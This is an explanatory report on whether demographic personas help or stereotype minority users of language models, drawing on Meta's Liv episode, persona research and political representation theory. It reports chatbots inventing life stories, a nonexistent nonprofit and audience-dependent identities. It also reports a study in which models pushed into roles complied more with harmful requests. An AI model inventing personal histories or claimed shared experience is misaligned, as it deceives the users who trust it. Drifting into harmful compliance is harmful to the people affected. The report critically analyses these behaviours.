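# Do demographic personas help language models serve minority users, or only stereotype them?

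## What a demographic persona is and how a model takes one on

A demographic persona is an identity, such as a race, gender, religion or disability, that someone gives to an AI assistant. The assistant is a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of writing to predict the next words and answers by making such predictions one after another. A developer can give it an identity with a written instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman") or with a name, a face, a voice or a dialect. Some users want this. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use AI companions and found that they looked to such characters for familiarity with their own background and for the outlook of other groups. The participants disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypes.

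### Liv

In 2023 Meta launched 28 AI characters that people could message. One was Liv, whose Instagram biography began "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". Many of the characters attracted few users and faded from view, according to a column in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures. At the end of 2024, a Meta vice-president told the *Financial Times* that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as human accounts do, and people went looking for the existing ones.

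Karen Attiah, then a columnist at the *Washington Post*, exchanged messages with Meta's chatbot Liv on 3 January 2025 and posted the screenshots. She described the conversation in the NPR interview *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025). When she asked how Liv celebrated its African American heritage, the reply mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, and a mother famous for her collard greens and fried chicken. Attiah compared the reply to a Hallmark card. The phrase "digital blackface" likens such an account to the white performers who once painted their faces to play Black characters.

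Liv's life story also changed with the audience. For Attiah, Liv had a Black father from Georgia and a white mother of Polish and Irish descent. *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025) reported that the same account was Italian American for a white friend of Attiah's.

Liv's replies about its makers made headlines. When asked who had built it, the account listed ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man, and later produced the sentence "My existence currently perpetuates harm." These replies are safer to read as more of the same fiction than as a confession. Morrow (2025), in *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*, questioned another of the characters, "Grandpa Brian", supposedly a retired Black businessman from Harlem. It said a New York nonprofit had helped its makers interview 100 retirees. The nonprofit does not exist,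 and Brian's description of the team changed when Morrow pressed the point. Attiah told NPR that she did not take Liv's statements at face value. Meta did not respond to NPR, or to Morrow's follow-up questions about Brian.

Liv's profile went blank while Attiah was still chatting with it. Meta removed all 28 characters, according to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025). The company said it did so because a bug stopped people from blocking the accounts, and it did not mention the complaint about race. A spokeswoman called the characters an early experiment.

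The episode is weak evidence because it consists of screenshots covering about an hour, and nobody outside Meta knows what instructions the character was given. The screenshots show a model filling in a Black identity with stock details. They don't show whether the persona helps users, because in the exchanges that journalists reported, nobody asked Liv to explain a diagnosis or draft a letter to a landlord.

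### Whose identity?

Research on "personas" covers several practices, and the most important difference among them is whether the persona describes the assistant or the user. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of each. "You are a concerned mother" gives the assistant an identity, while "The user is a concerned mother" tells it about the person it is serving without changing its own character. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the literature the same way, into role-playing and personalisation.

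To match an assistant to a user, a system must learn the user's identity and give the assistant a persona that shares it. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) describes a system that does both. It holds a short preliminary chat with the user, then builds five characters who share the user's main concern but differ in details such as age or profession. It leaves unspecified any trait the user has not disclosed.

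Researchers also use personas when no user is present, giving a model a demographic profile and having it answer a questionnaire in place of a person with that profile. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes a growing literature in which these synthetic respondents, sometimes called "digital twins", replace human samples. This use serves the researcher, and the group the model imitates gets nothing from it.

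Much of the evidence on caricature, meaning output that exaggerates what people think typical of a group, comes from simulations of this kind. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, for example, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had models describe themselves, write a social media biography and answer opinion polls, each time as a member of a particular demographic group. The instruction is often word for word what a company might give its assistant, so the results do show which associations the words call up. But a request for a self-description makes identity the subject of the answer, and the same persona might affect the answer much less when the question is about something else, such as a lease.

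The tasks also differ in what counts as success. Lutz and colleagues treat differences between groups as a sign of bias in the self-descriptions, but expect them in the opinion polls and check them against real survey data. For an assistant, the test would be whether the user got better help, which neither task measures. Likewise, according to *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), measures of how well a model stays in character during a conversation do not transfer to predicting survey answers. Some designs fall in between, such as the prompts in *Unequal Voices* (2025) that have a model play a person of a given identity chatting with the user as a friend. The conversation is still about the character's own job, holidays and family.

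### From instruction to character

A persona prompt is the written instruction that gives a model its persona. It usually sits in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the conversation and takes priority over what the user types. As Neumann and colleagues describe, the company that develops the model writes the base instructions, a business that builds a product on the model adds its own (such as an order to suggest healthy recipes), and the user's message comes last. Users see only their own part, and some system prompts even include an instruction to keep the rest confidential. Somebody chatting with a character like Liv therefore can't reliably find out whether the prompt contains the sentence "You are a Black woman", a list of favourite foods, or a whole biography.

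The model then continues the text, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this produces a character. During pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict the next words of books, articles and forum posts. In a story where Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model has to keep track of what David wants in order to continue the text. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who can write many characters, which they call personas.

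An instruction such as "You are a Hispanic woman" specifies the speaker, which makes some continuations more likely than others. It doesn't mention a job, family, town or opinions, so the model has to draw whatever the answer needs beyond ethnicity and gender from associations in its training text. Wang and colleagues call personas "race-coded" when the prompt states a race but doesn't ask for stereotypical traits, so any such traits in the output were added by the model.

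By the time a model receives the instruction, a second phase of training, called post-training, has already taught it to answer as a helpful AI. Marks and colleagues propose that this phase selects one character from the many and refines it, and that people normally talk to this character, "the Assistant". A model with no assigned persona answers as this default assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains.

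Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They proceeded as follows:

1. They drew up 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. They put the same 240 questions to the models under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role, and kept the answers in which the model really did play the part.
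3. They recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it writes, and averaged them into a profile for each role.
4. They searched for the directions along which these profiles differ most.

In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or unworldly figures (bard, ghost, hermit) to roles like consultant, reviewer and analyst. The default assistant sat almost at the end of it. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the edge, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer edge on the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues then defined the "Assistant Axis" as the average profile of the default assistant minus the average profile of the other roles.

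A model's position on this axis affects how completely it takes on a role. When Qwen was told "You are an economist" and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers altered its activations to push it away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. So a model can adopt a persona while still identifying as an AI, or the persona can replace that identity and come with an invented past. Liv's father from Georgia and mother of Polish and Irish descent are invented details of the second kind. Some developers forbid the extreme case. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a rule from the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even while playing another persona.

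In the same study, the further a role took Qwen from the Assistant end, the more often it went along with a harmful request in the next turn, with a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52). The role itself also mattered, since a demon complied more than an angel even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant end. The roles that the paper names are mostly occupations, temperaments and creatures, so the idea that a race or a religion in the prompt moves a model in the same way is an inference, though a natural one. All three models are also well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

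The default assistant still has a manner of its own, secular and professional, which will be more familiar to some users than to others. When Lu and colleagues pushed models that had not yet gone through post-training towards the Assistant end, the text they produced featured therapists and consultants more and mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less. This manner is a separate issue from whose judgments the default assistant reproduces, and from people's tendency to imagine AI as White, which Wang and colleagues note.

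### What the user sees and what the model writes

A company can give a chatbot a persona that never reaches the model, for example by adding a face to the chat window and leaving the text unchanged.

| Way of giving a persona | Does it change the model's text? | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Yes | Only what shows in the answers |
| Name | Yes if it stands in the prompt; no if only the screen shows it | The name on the screen |
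| Face or profile picture | No, unless the prompt describes it too | The picture |
| Voice | No, where separate software reads out finished text | The sound |
| Dialect | Yes, because the dialect is in the wording | The wording itself |

Wang and colleagues built a test chatbot that separates the identity users see from the identity the model is instructed to enact. Participants chose a race and gender for their companion, and the screen displayed both throughout. One version had instructions to enact the chosen race and bring it up naturally. The other had instructions that its character had no race and must not claim one, even if the user asked. Nobody told the participants which version they had. A study that changes only the displayed identity can thus measure how users react to an identity, but it cannot show whether the identity makes the answers better or worse.

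The wording of a written persona instruction also matters. Lutz and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and found nine common types of persona prompt, which combine three ways of setting up the role with three ways of signalling the group. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe a third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or stage an interview in which the speaker states her identity. It can name the group in ordinary words, list it like a form ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only hint at it with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Names and interviews produced less stereotyped text than the alternatives, perhaps partly because explicit labels are more closely associated with generalisations about the group in the training text. Any result about personas therefore depends partly on the phrasing used.

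### Minority users and the questions that follow

Lutz and colleagues borrow from linguistics the idea of a marked group, whose membership people tend to mention rather than take for granted. They treat White and male as the unmarked categories. In this report, "minority users" means people who belong to a marked group in the society where they use the assistant, by race, ethnicity, gender, sexuality, religion, disability or dialect. The size of the group doesn't matter, so women are included. Neumann and colleagues cover a broader range with their 50 descriptors, which are based on the categories that European data protection law specially protects and also include political opinions and trade union membership.

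Whether a persona serves these users depends on several questions. Political theorists have long asked whether a representative who resembles people will also act in their interests, and studies of doctors and teachers can test the idea on human helpers. If resemblance does help among humans, a model still has to produce it without caricature, reflect the group's actual judgments, and reason as accurately as it did before. Users then have to trust the model enough to rely on its right answers, while still rejecting its wrong ones. Similar difficulties arise when a model speaks a user's dialect, or knows or guesses who the user is. The last question is whether a model needs a persona at all if people want a matching assistant for its knowledge of their culture.

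## What representation theory says about resembling people and acting for them

Most political theorists start from the definition in Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), that to represent people is to make them present again where they are absent. Pitkin noticed that people use the word in several ways and that some quarrels about representatives come from mixing them up. She separated four kinds of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists with the standard for each. The last column of the table below applies them to an AI assistant.

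| Kind | What it consists of | How to judge a representative | For an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | A procedure that gives someone the position, and a way to sanction or remove them | Only by whether they hold the position properly and can lose it | Who chose it, and who can correct it or switch it off |
| Descriptive | Resemblance in looks, interests or experience | By the accuracy of the likeness | Whether the persona is a good likeness of the group |
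| Symbolic | Standing for people, as an emblem does | By whether those people accept it | Whether users feel that it stands for them |
| Substantive | Acting in people's interests | By whether the results serve them | Whether users get better help |

A persona prompt makes a model resemble members of a group. Expecting this to get minority users better help requires a reason to think that resembling people leads to acting better for them, and Pitkin doubted that it does even among politicians. She thought constituents should choose representatives for what they do, regardless of what they look like. She also thought that descriptive representation leaves no room for accountability, because a representative who merely resembles people is like a portrait, which can be judged for accuracy but not held responsible for anything.

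Whether someone is acting in another person's interest is also hard to judge. Pitkin distinguished what people want from what is good for them, whether or not they want it. A tenant may want to hear that she can stop paying rent until the heating works, and an assistant that agrees with her may get her evicted. Theorists have never agreed on how to measure interests, so many political scientists study stated preferences instead. The same shortcut for assistants would be to ask users whether they liked the answer.

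Some researchers try to build substantive representation directly. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) discusses attempts to train models as proxies for individual citizens, for example by predicting a person's political preferences from survey data on the 2022 Brazilian election. Such a proxy succeeds if it gets the citizen's preferences right, even if it doesn't sound like her.

A persona also represents people by portraying them, which it can do without acting on their behalf. Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes acting for others (x represents y) from portraying something as something (x represents y as z). Liv's references to collard greens and Kwanzaa portrayed Black family life as a set of well-known customs, and would have done so even if the next message had given excellent advice about a lease. So a persona can do a group a disservice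 by how it portrays that group, even when it serves the user well.

### Presence

The political theorist Anne Phillips wrote one of the best-known defences of descriptive representation. *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence* (Phillips, 2000) contrasts a politics of ideas with a politics of presence. In a politics of ideas, an assembly is fair if the opinions inside it match those of the electorate, regardless of who voices them. A politics of presence also requires the assembly to include members of the groups that make up the electorate.

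Phillips argues that a politician's sex or ethnicity matters because people want politicians to use their judgement. Judgement depends on knowledge, and people acquire knowledge through their own experience, so the more a representative decides for herself, the more her life history counts. It would hardly matter if politicians only carried out programmes they had promised in advance. Phillips (2017) adds that voters can't easily infer a politician's view on one issue, such as abortion, from her view on another, such as nationalising the banks, which gives them a reason to look at what she has lived through.

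Part of this applies to assistants. A chatbot that reads out a clinic's opening hours has no discretion, so its identity can't affect the answer. One that helps a patient decide whether a symptom needs a doctor has a good deal of discretion. But a model's judgement comes from its training, and the sentence "You are a Hispanic woman" doesn't add a life history to that training.

Phillips also distinguishes between representing a group's interests and representing its perspectives. She finds it plausible that a well-informed agricultural expert could represent the interests of farmers, but much less plausible that a well-informed man could represent the perspectives of women, because a perspective depends on a person's position in society. A model may contain a lot of information about a group's interests, but it has no position in society, and a persona doesn't give it one.

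### Mansbridge's contingent yes

In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the Harvard political scientist Jane Mansbridge agrees with the critics that descriptive representation should be judged mainly by whether it serves people's substantive interests. She also points out that "descriptive" covers shared experience as well as visible traits, so a legislator who has farmed is a descriptive representative of farmers.

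Her answer to the question in the title is a "contingent yes". Shared identity is worth its costs for disadvantaged groups in four situations:

1. Mistrust between groups blocks communication.
2. Interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that parties and candidates have not yet taken positions on them.
3. Society has treated the group as unfit to rule.
4. Past discrimination has left the group with little sense that the government is legitimate.

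In the first two, she argues, people get better substantive representation. The other two concern wider social goods.

Mansbridge also limits the claim by type of task. When a legislature only has to add up known interests, a right-handed politician who fears losing the next election will vote for left-handers' interests as reliably as a left-hander would. Identity matters more in deliberation, when people are still working out what their interests are and have to explain them to others. By the same reasoning, the theory applies to open-ended advice. A user who knows what she wants and only needs a form filled in has nothing to gain from an assistant that matches her demographics.

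### Mistrust

Mansbridge's main example concerns the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of women's equality in the US Constitution. In 1970 Birch Bayh was arguably the senator most sympathetic to it. He suggested wording modelled on the Fourteenth Amendment, but activists for the amendment rejected it as too weak. They distrusted Bayh, all the more because a young man on his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical". Mansbridge thinks Bayh's wording would have cleared up an uncertainty that later contributed to the amendment's defeat, and that a powerful woman senator might have persuaded the activists to accept it.

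People who share an experience of subordination can often read each other's signals and trust each other more easily. Mansbridge argues that the deeper the gulf between a dominant and a subordinate group, the more descriptive representation they need to bridge it.

An assistant with a persona can at least display the signals. A user who expects condescension may relax, describe her problem more fully and take a sound recommendation she would otherwise have dismissed. None of this requires the assistant to have lived experience. If she mentions a symptom she would have kept to herself, the advice itself may also improve because the model has more information.

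In politics, the signals are useful as evidence of shared experience. Mansbridge describes Black constituents who judged a legislator by his accent, body language and choice of words as well as his skin colour, and inferred that he had lived much as they had. But that inference is always false when a model produces the same signals.

Mansbridge calls signals of this kind "pseudo-description". Her example is President Gerald Ford, who tried and failed to eat a tamale in front of Mexican American voters while campaigning in Texas. Familiarity with a group's food is a rough test of whether a politician understands the group, and a politician can fail it, as Ford did. A language model will nearly always pass, since food is among the best-documented parts of any culture, and passing is little evidence of how well the model will explain a tenancy law.

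Mistrust may also be justified. If an assistant serves a group badly, caution protects the group's members, and a persona could remove that caution without improving the service.

### Interests that nobody has put into words

In 1993 Senator Jesse Helms added an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew a design patent for the United Daughters of the Confederacy. The design featured the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, noticed the amendment, objected, and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes. The flag had almost certainly never come up in her campaign, and without her the amendment would have passed unnoticed, so fear of voters can't explain what she did. Mansbridge attributes her objection to a sensibility that came from experience.

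A language model has no experience of this kind, although its training text includes a great deal by people who have it. Mansbridge accepts that right-handers can learn many of the perspectives of left-handers through reading, conversation and living with them, but a model learns from text alone. Few people are likely to have written about uncrystallized interests, so a model has the least to draw on where Mansbridge thinks shared experience is most useful.

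However, an interest that is new to a user can be familiar to others. A woman who lost her sight last year may not know what adjustments to ask her employer for, but thousands of blind employees have described theirs, and an assistant can pass that knowledge on. Telling a model "You are a blind woman" might prompt it to mention a screen reader it would otherwise have left out. But "Consider what blind employees usually ask for" might work just as well, without asking the model to pretend to be blind.

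The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, has examined the claim that only members can understand a group. In its strongest form, the claim is that outsiders have no access to the group's values and perspectives. That would rule out a language model, but it would also mean that members could never explain the group to outsiders, which is much of what representatives do. The weaker claim, that members usually understand more, is easier to believe. It allows that a model could be useful, but gives no reason to assign the model a member's persona.

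### Who can lead, and who belongs

The third and fourth situations concern what other people see. Mansbridge argues that when a legislature contains few women or Black members, their absence suggests that such people can't rule, which affects how every member of the group is seen. She compares this with women's sport. Once schools and universities funded it and newspapers covered it, being female no longer implied being unathletic, even for women who never played. Phillips makes the related argument that role models in office can encourage others to follow. Mansbridge cares more about changing the minds of advantaged groups.

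A legislator from a marginalized group can suggest that its members are fit to rule because the legislator really holds power. A company can give its tax assistant a Black woman's face without employing any Black accountants. Fictional experts might still shift expectations a little, as television characters may, but they might also shift them the wrong way. Assistants take orders, so showing users many Black or female characters designed to be obliging would be unlikely to suggest that Black people or women are fit to rule.

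In discussing legitimacy, Mansbridge recalls a photograph of five congresswomen charging up the Senate steps in 1991 to demand a delay during the fight over Clarence Thomas's nomination to the Supreme Court. It made some women feel represented in a way that no picture of male legislators could have. The congresswomen also took part in the events that followed, but a persona could produce a similar feeling of inclusion even when nobody from the group has had any say in how the company designs, tests or sells the assistant.

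Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed replacing human participants with AI. Half of them gave greater diversity as a reason. Agnew and colleagues object that the substitution removes the participants' role in development and what researchers would have learned from working with them.

A demographic persona can still do a more modest good. If a hospital's chatbot appears in a headscarf, a Muslim patient may conclude that the hospital expected patients like her. The hospital is sending that message, and it is true if the hospital did think about Muslim patients. By Pitkin's standard, symbolic representation succeeds if the people concerned accept it.

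Each part of Mansbridge's argument starts from a person who has lived through certain experiences, has ties to others who have had them, and can lose their support, so a sceptic can say that none of it applies to a persona. Some effects, however, depend only on the user, who may feel less wary or more welcome even if there is no such person behind the persona. But Mansbridge valued trust because it let people benefit from a representative who understood them, and a persona can raise trust without raising understanding. The persona's value then depends on the quality of the advice.

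### What it costs

Mansbridge lists several drawbacks of descriptive representation, and some of them are greater when the representative is a machine. Critics most often object that choosing by identity means accepting less talent. She answers that the loss is negligible when voters or parties have many able candidates, because plenty of good ones remain even if they consider only women. Her answer doesn't apply to personas. Prompting a model to answer as a Hispanic person adds an instruction to an existing model rather than selecting from a pool of equally able ones, and that instruction may change how well the model reasons.

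Resemblance can also weaken accountability. Mansbridge warns that a representative's identity may "lull voters" into thinking that someone is looking after their interests. She expects the danger to ease as voters have a larger number of descriptive representatives to compare, and as groups learn to judge them by conduct. For example, the NAACP and the Congressional Black Caucus opposed Clarence Thomas, who is Black, when President Bush nominated him to the Supreme Court. Individual users of a language model are less able to make such judgments, because they see only their own conversations and a wrong answer about a drug interaction can read just like a right one.

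Representatives may also owe loyalty to others besides the people they resemble. In the British election of 1997, the share of women MPs doubled from about 9 to 18 per cent, largely because of Labour's efforts to select women. The new government then ended special benefits for single parents. Phillips asks what right the new Labour women would have had to oppose this, since voters had elected them as Labour candidates. Similarly, a letting agency could give its chatbot the ethnicity of most of its tenants, but the system prompt would still contain the agency's instructions.

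Mansbridge considers the greatest drawback to be essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some essential nature that nobody else has. She thinks this tendency is part of thinking itself. Most people who hear the word "table", for example, picture something brown with four legs. The remedy in politics is to have several representatives from the group who disagree with each other. She argues that Black Americans were better represented by a Congress that included both William Gray and George Crockett than they would have been with only one of them. Gray did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, while Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa.

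A persona prompt removes the remedy, because one written character may talk to a million people, and the prompt often gives only the name of her group. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem, in which a model has to combine a political party's speeches, votes and documents into one position without losing the party's internal disagreements. Those disagreements are at least on record, whereas a prompt such as "You are a Muslim" includes nothing about how Muslims disagree with each other.

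Even a persona that closely resembles a user may match her on traits that matter little to her. *Descriptive Presentation* points out that sorting representatives by visible traits misses how central a trait is to a person's identity. An assistant whose persona shares a user's race may be of little interest to her if she thinks of herself first as a Pentecostal or a wheelchair user.

Suzanne Dovi (2002), in *Preferable descriptive representatives*, argues that disadvantaged groups need criteria for choosing representatives from among their own members, and should prefer those who have strong mutual relationships with the group's dispossessed subgroups. For example, a wealthy lawyer and a tenants' organiser may both be Latina, but Dovi's criterion gives a reason to prefer the organiser if she and poor Latina tenants know each other. A fictional character has no such relationships, though the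 people who write and maintain it might.

Rejecting personas because of essentialism has its own drawback. *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes* describes this dilemma in politics, where denying that women need women representatives can look like support for keeping men in charge. Phillips similarly says that giving up categories altogether would leave us unable to describe how societies disadvantage whole groups. The alternative to a persona is the default assistant, and criticism of personas doesn't show that the default serves minority users well.

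### Speaking as someone else

Pitkin's categories leave open whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged, a question the philosopher Linda Alcoff takes up in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991). One of her opening cases closely resembles a persona prompt. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote about the lives of Native Canadian women in the first person, as though she were Native herself. At a book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over" because her books were disempowering for Native authors, and Alcoff reports that Cameron agreed.

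Companies that have a model write "as a Black woman" face three objections that also apply to authors like Cameron, but replies that work for those authors don't always work for the companies.

The most obvious problem is deception. A model that writes "as a Black mother, I've been there" falsely claims both membership in a group and an experience, and implies a loyalty that doesn't exist. Defenders reply that users know they are reading fiction, at least where the product says plainly that the character is an AI. That reply works well for a companion app, where people come for the fiction, but less well for advice. If the user believes the claim of shared experience, the assistant has deceived her, and if she doesn't, she has no reason to extend the trust that shared experience would earn. The assistant can still honestly offer familiarity, such as a dialect she likes or references she doesn't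 have to explain, without inventing a personal history.

Appropriation is a separate complaint because it would still apply even if every reader knew the truth. In 1990 the Indigenous writer Lenore Keeshig-Tobias published an article in the *Globe and Mail* asking non-Natives to stop stealing Native stories. Many Indigenous writers at the time found the publishing industry closed to them, according to Broadview Press' page on *Stop Stealing Native Stories*. Other writers defended imaginative freedom. The novelist Sandra Birdsell answered in Books in Canada's *Whose Voice Is It, Anyway?* that writers must write whatever they choose, and that publishers and readers are free to decline it.

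Birdsell's reply is strong for novels, which compete with other novels and carry the author's name, but weaker for a service that a hospital or council chooses for the public. Salkin discusses the argument that outsiders may displace a group's own representatives. A council could cause this by pointing to its "Somali adviser" when residents ask for a Somali caseworker. The default assistant could also replace the caseworker, but it would be harder for the council to present it as a Somali presence.

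The third objection concerns who writes the character. Townsend and Lupin describe people whom others take to speak for a group, sometimes despite their protests, even though neither they nor the group accept them as its spokesperson. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom everyone else treats as speaking for all Black people. A persona encourages users outside the group to do the same. They may ask a "Muslim" assistant what Muslims think and take the answer as testimony.

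Salkin sets conditions for treating someone as a group's representative. It must be reasonable to believe that the person has the necessary knowledge, the person must be willing, and the group must authorise the person or be ready to do so. The audience must also have an answer to any standing presumption against treating the person as a representative. A character that a company's staff wrote for an advertising campaign has no authorisation from the group, regardless of how much information about the group its model contains.

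The best reply is that community members can write the persona themselves. Like a leaflet from a local organisation, the persona then has real people behind it who can consult others, take criticism and correct mistakes. Salkin asks for practices like these from anyone who speaks informally for an oppressed group. But this leaves open Dovi's question of which members do the writing. The writers also can't foresee every conversation, so the model will fill the gaps from its training, and what it adds will appear under their name.

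Letting users choose the persona addresses much of the worry about paternalism and gives the assistant a sort of authorisation from the person it serves. But in Pitkin's scheme, authorisation sets no standard for what a representative does afterwards, and a user can choose a persona she likes and still get bad advice from it. She also cannot consent on behalf of the other people it portrays.

Salkin also says that an outsider may properly represent a group when its members have asked for one, when the work would be too great a burden for them, or when coming forward might expose them to serious harm. A gay teenager who is afraid to ask anyone in his town has a good reason to consult an assistant. These reasons support help from an outsider who is open about being one, but not from an assistant that tells him it is gay.

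### A simple test

For ordinary advice, the trade-off between trust and accuracy fits into a short formula. Let *u* be the chance that the user acts on the advice and *q* the chance that the advice is right. Suppose that acting on right advice gains her 1, acting on wrong advice costs her 1, and ignoring the advice changes nothing. The expected value is then

*u* × [*q* − (1 − *q*)] = *u*(2*q* − 1).

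In an invented example, users act on the default assistant's advice half the time, and the advice is right nine times in ten. If acting on right advice scores 1 and acting on wrong advice scores −1, the assistant's value is 0.50 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.40. A persona raises the chance that users act to 0.60 but lowers accuracy to 0.80, so the value falls to 0.60 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.36. If the persona left accuracy at 0.90, the value would rise to 0.48. The last column shows the values when acting on wrong advice scores −5, as it might with medicines.

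| Invented case | *u* | *q* | Value if harm is 1 | Value if harm is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Persona, less accurate | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| Persona, equally accurate | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

With equal gain and harm, this persona beats the default only if its accuracy stays above about 0.83. A fairly large rise in uptake, from 50 to 60 per cent, therefore makes up for a loss of less than seven points of accuracy. With the greater harm from errors, the less accurate persona is worse than no advice. If advice is wrong more than half the time, extra trust makes users worse off even when gain and harm are equal.

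Mansbridge's argument about mistrust mainly implies that shared identity raises *u*. Shared identity can also raise *q* if users who feel at ease describe their problems better. Her argument about uncrystallized interests concerns *q*, since a representative who notices what others miss gives better advice. The formula leaves out whether users feel welcome, whether they are deceived, and how a persona portrays its group to everyone else, so a company could score well on it while treating people badly in those respects.

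It also assumes that users are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice, but they can often tell the difference to some extent. In that case *u* splits into *a*, the chance of following right advice, and *b*, the chance of following wrong advice. With gain and harm again at 1, the value becomes *qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*. A persona helps most if it raises *a* and leaves *b* unchanged. Trust based on the assistant's apparent identity will tend to raise both, because the identity is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

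## What happens when human helpers share the identity of those they help

Studies of doctors, teachers and politicians can show whether people get better help from members of their own group. Medical researchers call this match "concordance". *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance in optimizing health*, a systematic review of research on Black patients in the United States, found the most consistent benefits in patients' experience of care, including trust and communication, and less consistent evidence on clinical outcomes. Much of the research was observational, with no random assignment of patients to doctors. Patients who seek out a doctor of their own race may differ from those who don't, so studies with random matching deserve more weight.

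### The Oakland experiment

Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, invited Black men in Oakland, California, to a free health screening. They recruited 1,374 men, mostly in barbershops, and offered them $50 and a free ride to attend. About half came, and 637 completed the study. A computer randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six of them Black and eight White or Asian American. The researchers told all the doctors to encourage every patient to accept every service.

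Alone in a room, each man first saw his doctor's surname and a large photograph of the doctor on a tablet and ticked the services he wanted. He then met the doctor and could change his choices.

| Service | Chose it on the tablet, non-Black doctor | Difference with a Black doctor | Chose it after the meeting, non-Black doctor | Difference with a Black doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 56% | +2.5 points | 72% | +10.7 points |
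| Body mass index | 50% | +2.3 | 60% | +16.1 |
| Diabetes (blood sample) | 37% | +5.0 | 42% | +20.4 |
| Cholesterol (blood sample) | 35% | +1.0 | 36% | +25.6 |
| Flu shot (percentages are for men offered no payment) | 20% | −0.9 | 18% | +10.0 |

The photograph of a Black doctor made no detectable difference. For the four screenings together, its estimated effect was 2.7 percentage points with a standard error of 4.0, so a benefit of up to about ten points remains possible. The men were evidently reading the screen, because an offer of $10 raised the share who chose the flu shot by 30 points.

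The difference appeared once the men met their doctors. Non-Black doctors persuaded many of them to have their blood pressure taken but almost none to take the cholesterol test. Black doctors raised uptake of everything, most of all the tests that required a blood sample.

The study had only 14 doctors, and the six Black ones might have happened to be more persuasive. To check, Alsan and colleagues reassigned the label "Black" among the doctors in all 3,003 possible ways and counted how often a gap as large as the real one appeared. This happened less than 5 per cent of the time for diabetes, cholesterol and flu, but more than 20 per cent of the time for blood pressure and body mass index. A gap of about 11 points remained when they left out the most persuasive Black doctor and the least persuasive non-Black doctor.

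### What the doctors did differently

Alsan and colleagues think the Black doctors and their patients communicated better. Men who saw a Black doctor were 10 percentage points more likely to raise other health matters, and their doctors wrote more notes about them. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own. The notes also suggest that patients more often gave non-Black doctors polite excuses. When non-Black doctors mentioned a patient's regular physician, 60 per cent of the time it was to record that the patient would get the test from that physician instead, compared with 14 per cent for Black doctors.

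General skill is a poor explanation. The two groups of doctors had similar experience and did about equally well on medical exam questions, and more of the non-Black doctors had trained in internal medicine. The twelve clients who were not Black were 20 percentage points less likely to accept the blood tests and flu shot from a Black doctor than from a non-Black doctor. The sample is tiny, but this is weak evidence against the idea that the Black doctors were better with everyone.

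Trust probably mattered too. Fifty men had said beforehand that they would "not at all" trust doctors to make decisions for them. Meeting a Black doctor raised their uptake of the invasive services by 14 points more than it did among men who trusted doctors completely. This fits Mansbridge's argument that shared identity helps most where there is mistrust between groups. In a separate survey of 1,490 Black and White men, about half chose a doctor of their own race as the best qualified. More chose one as the most likely to understand their concerns: nearly 65 per cent of Black men and 70 per cent of White men.

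Patient satisfaction did not reflect any of this. The men rated their visits at about 4.8 out of 5 whichever doctor they saw, and 99 per cent would have recommended their doctor. A company that compared two assistants by user ratings could likewise miss a large difference in what people do after using them.

Alsan and colleagues estimate that the extra screening could close 19 per cent of the gap in cardiovascular deaths between Black and White men. This projection assumes that everyone with a bad result gets treatment and sticks to it. The experiment itself measured which services men accepted. Medical guidelines support these services, so persuading more men to accept them meant better care.

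### A face and a script

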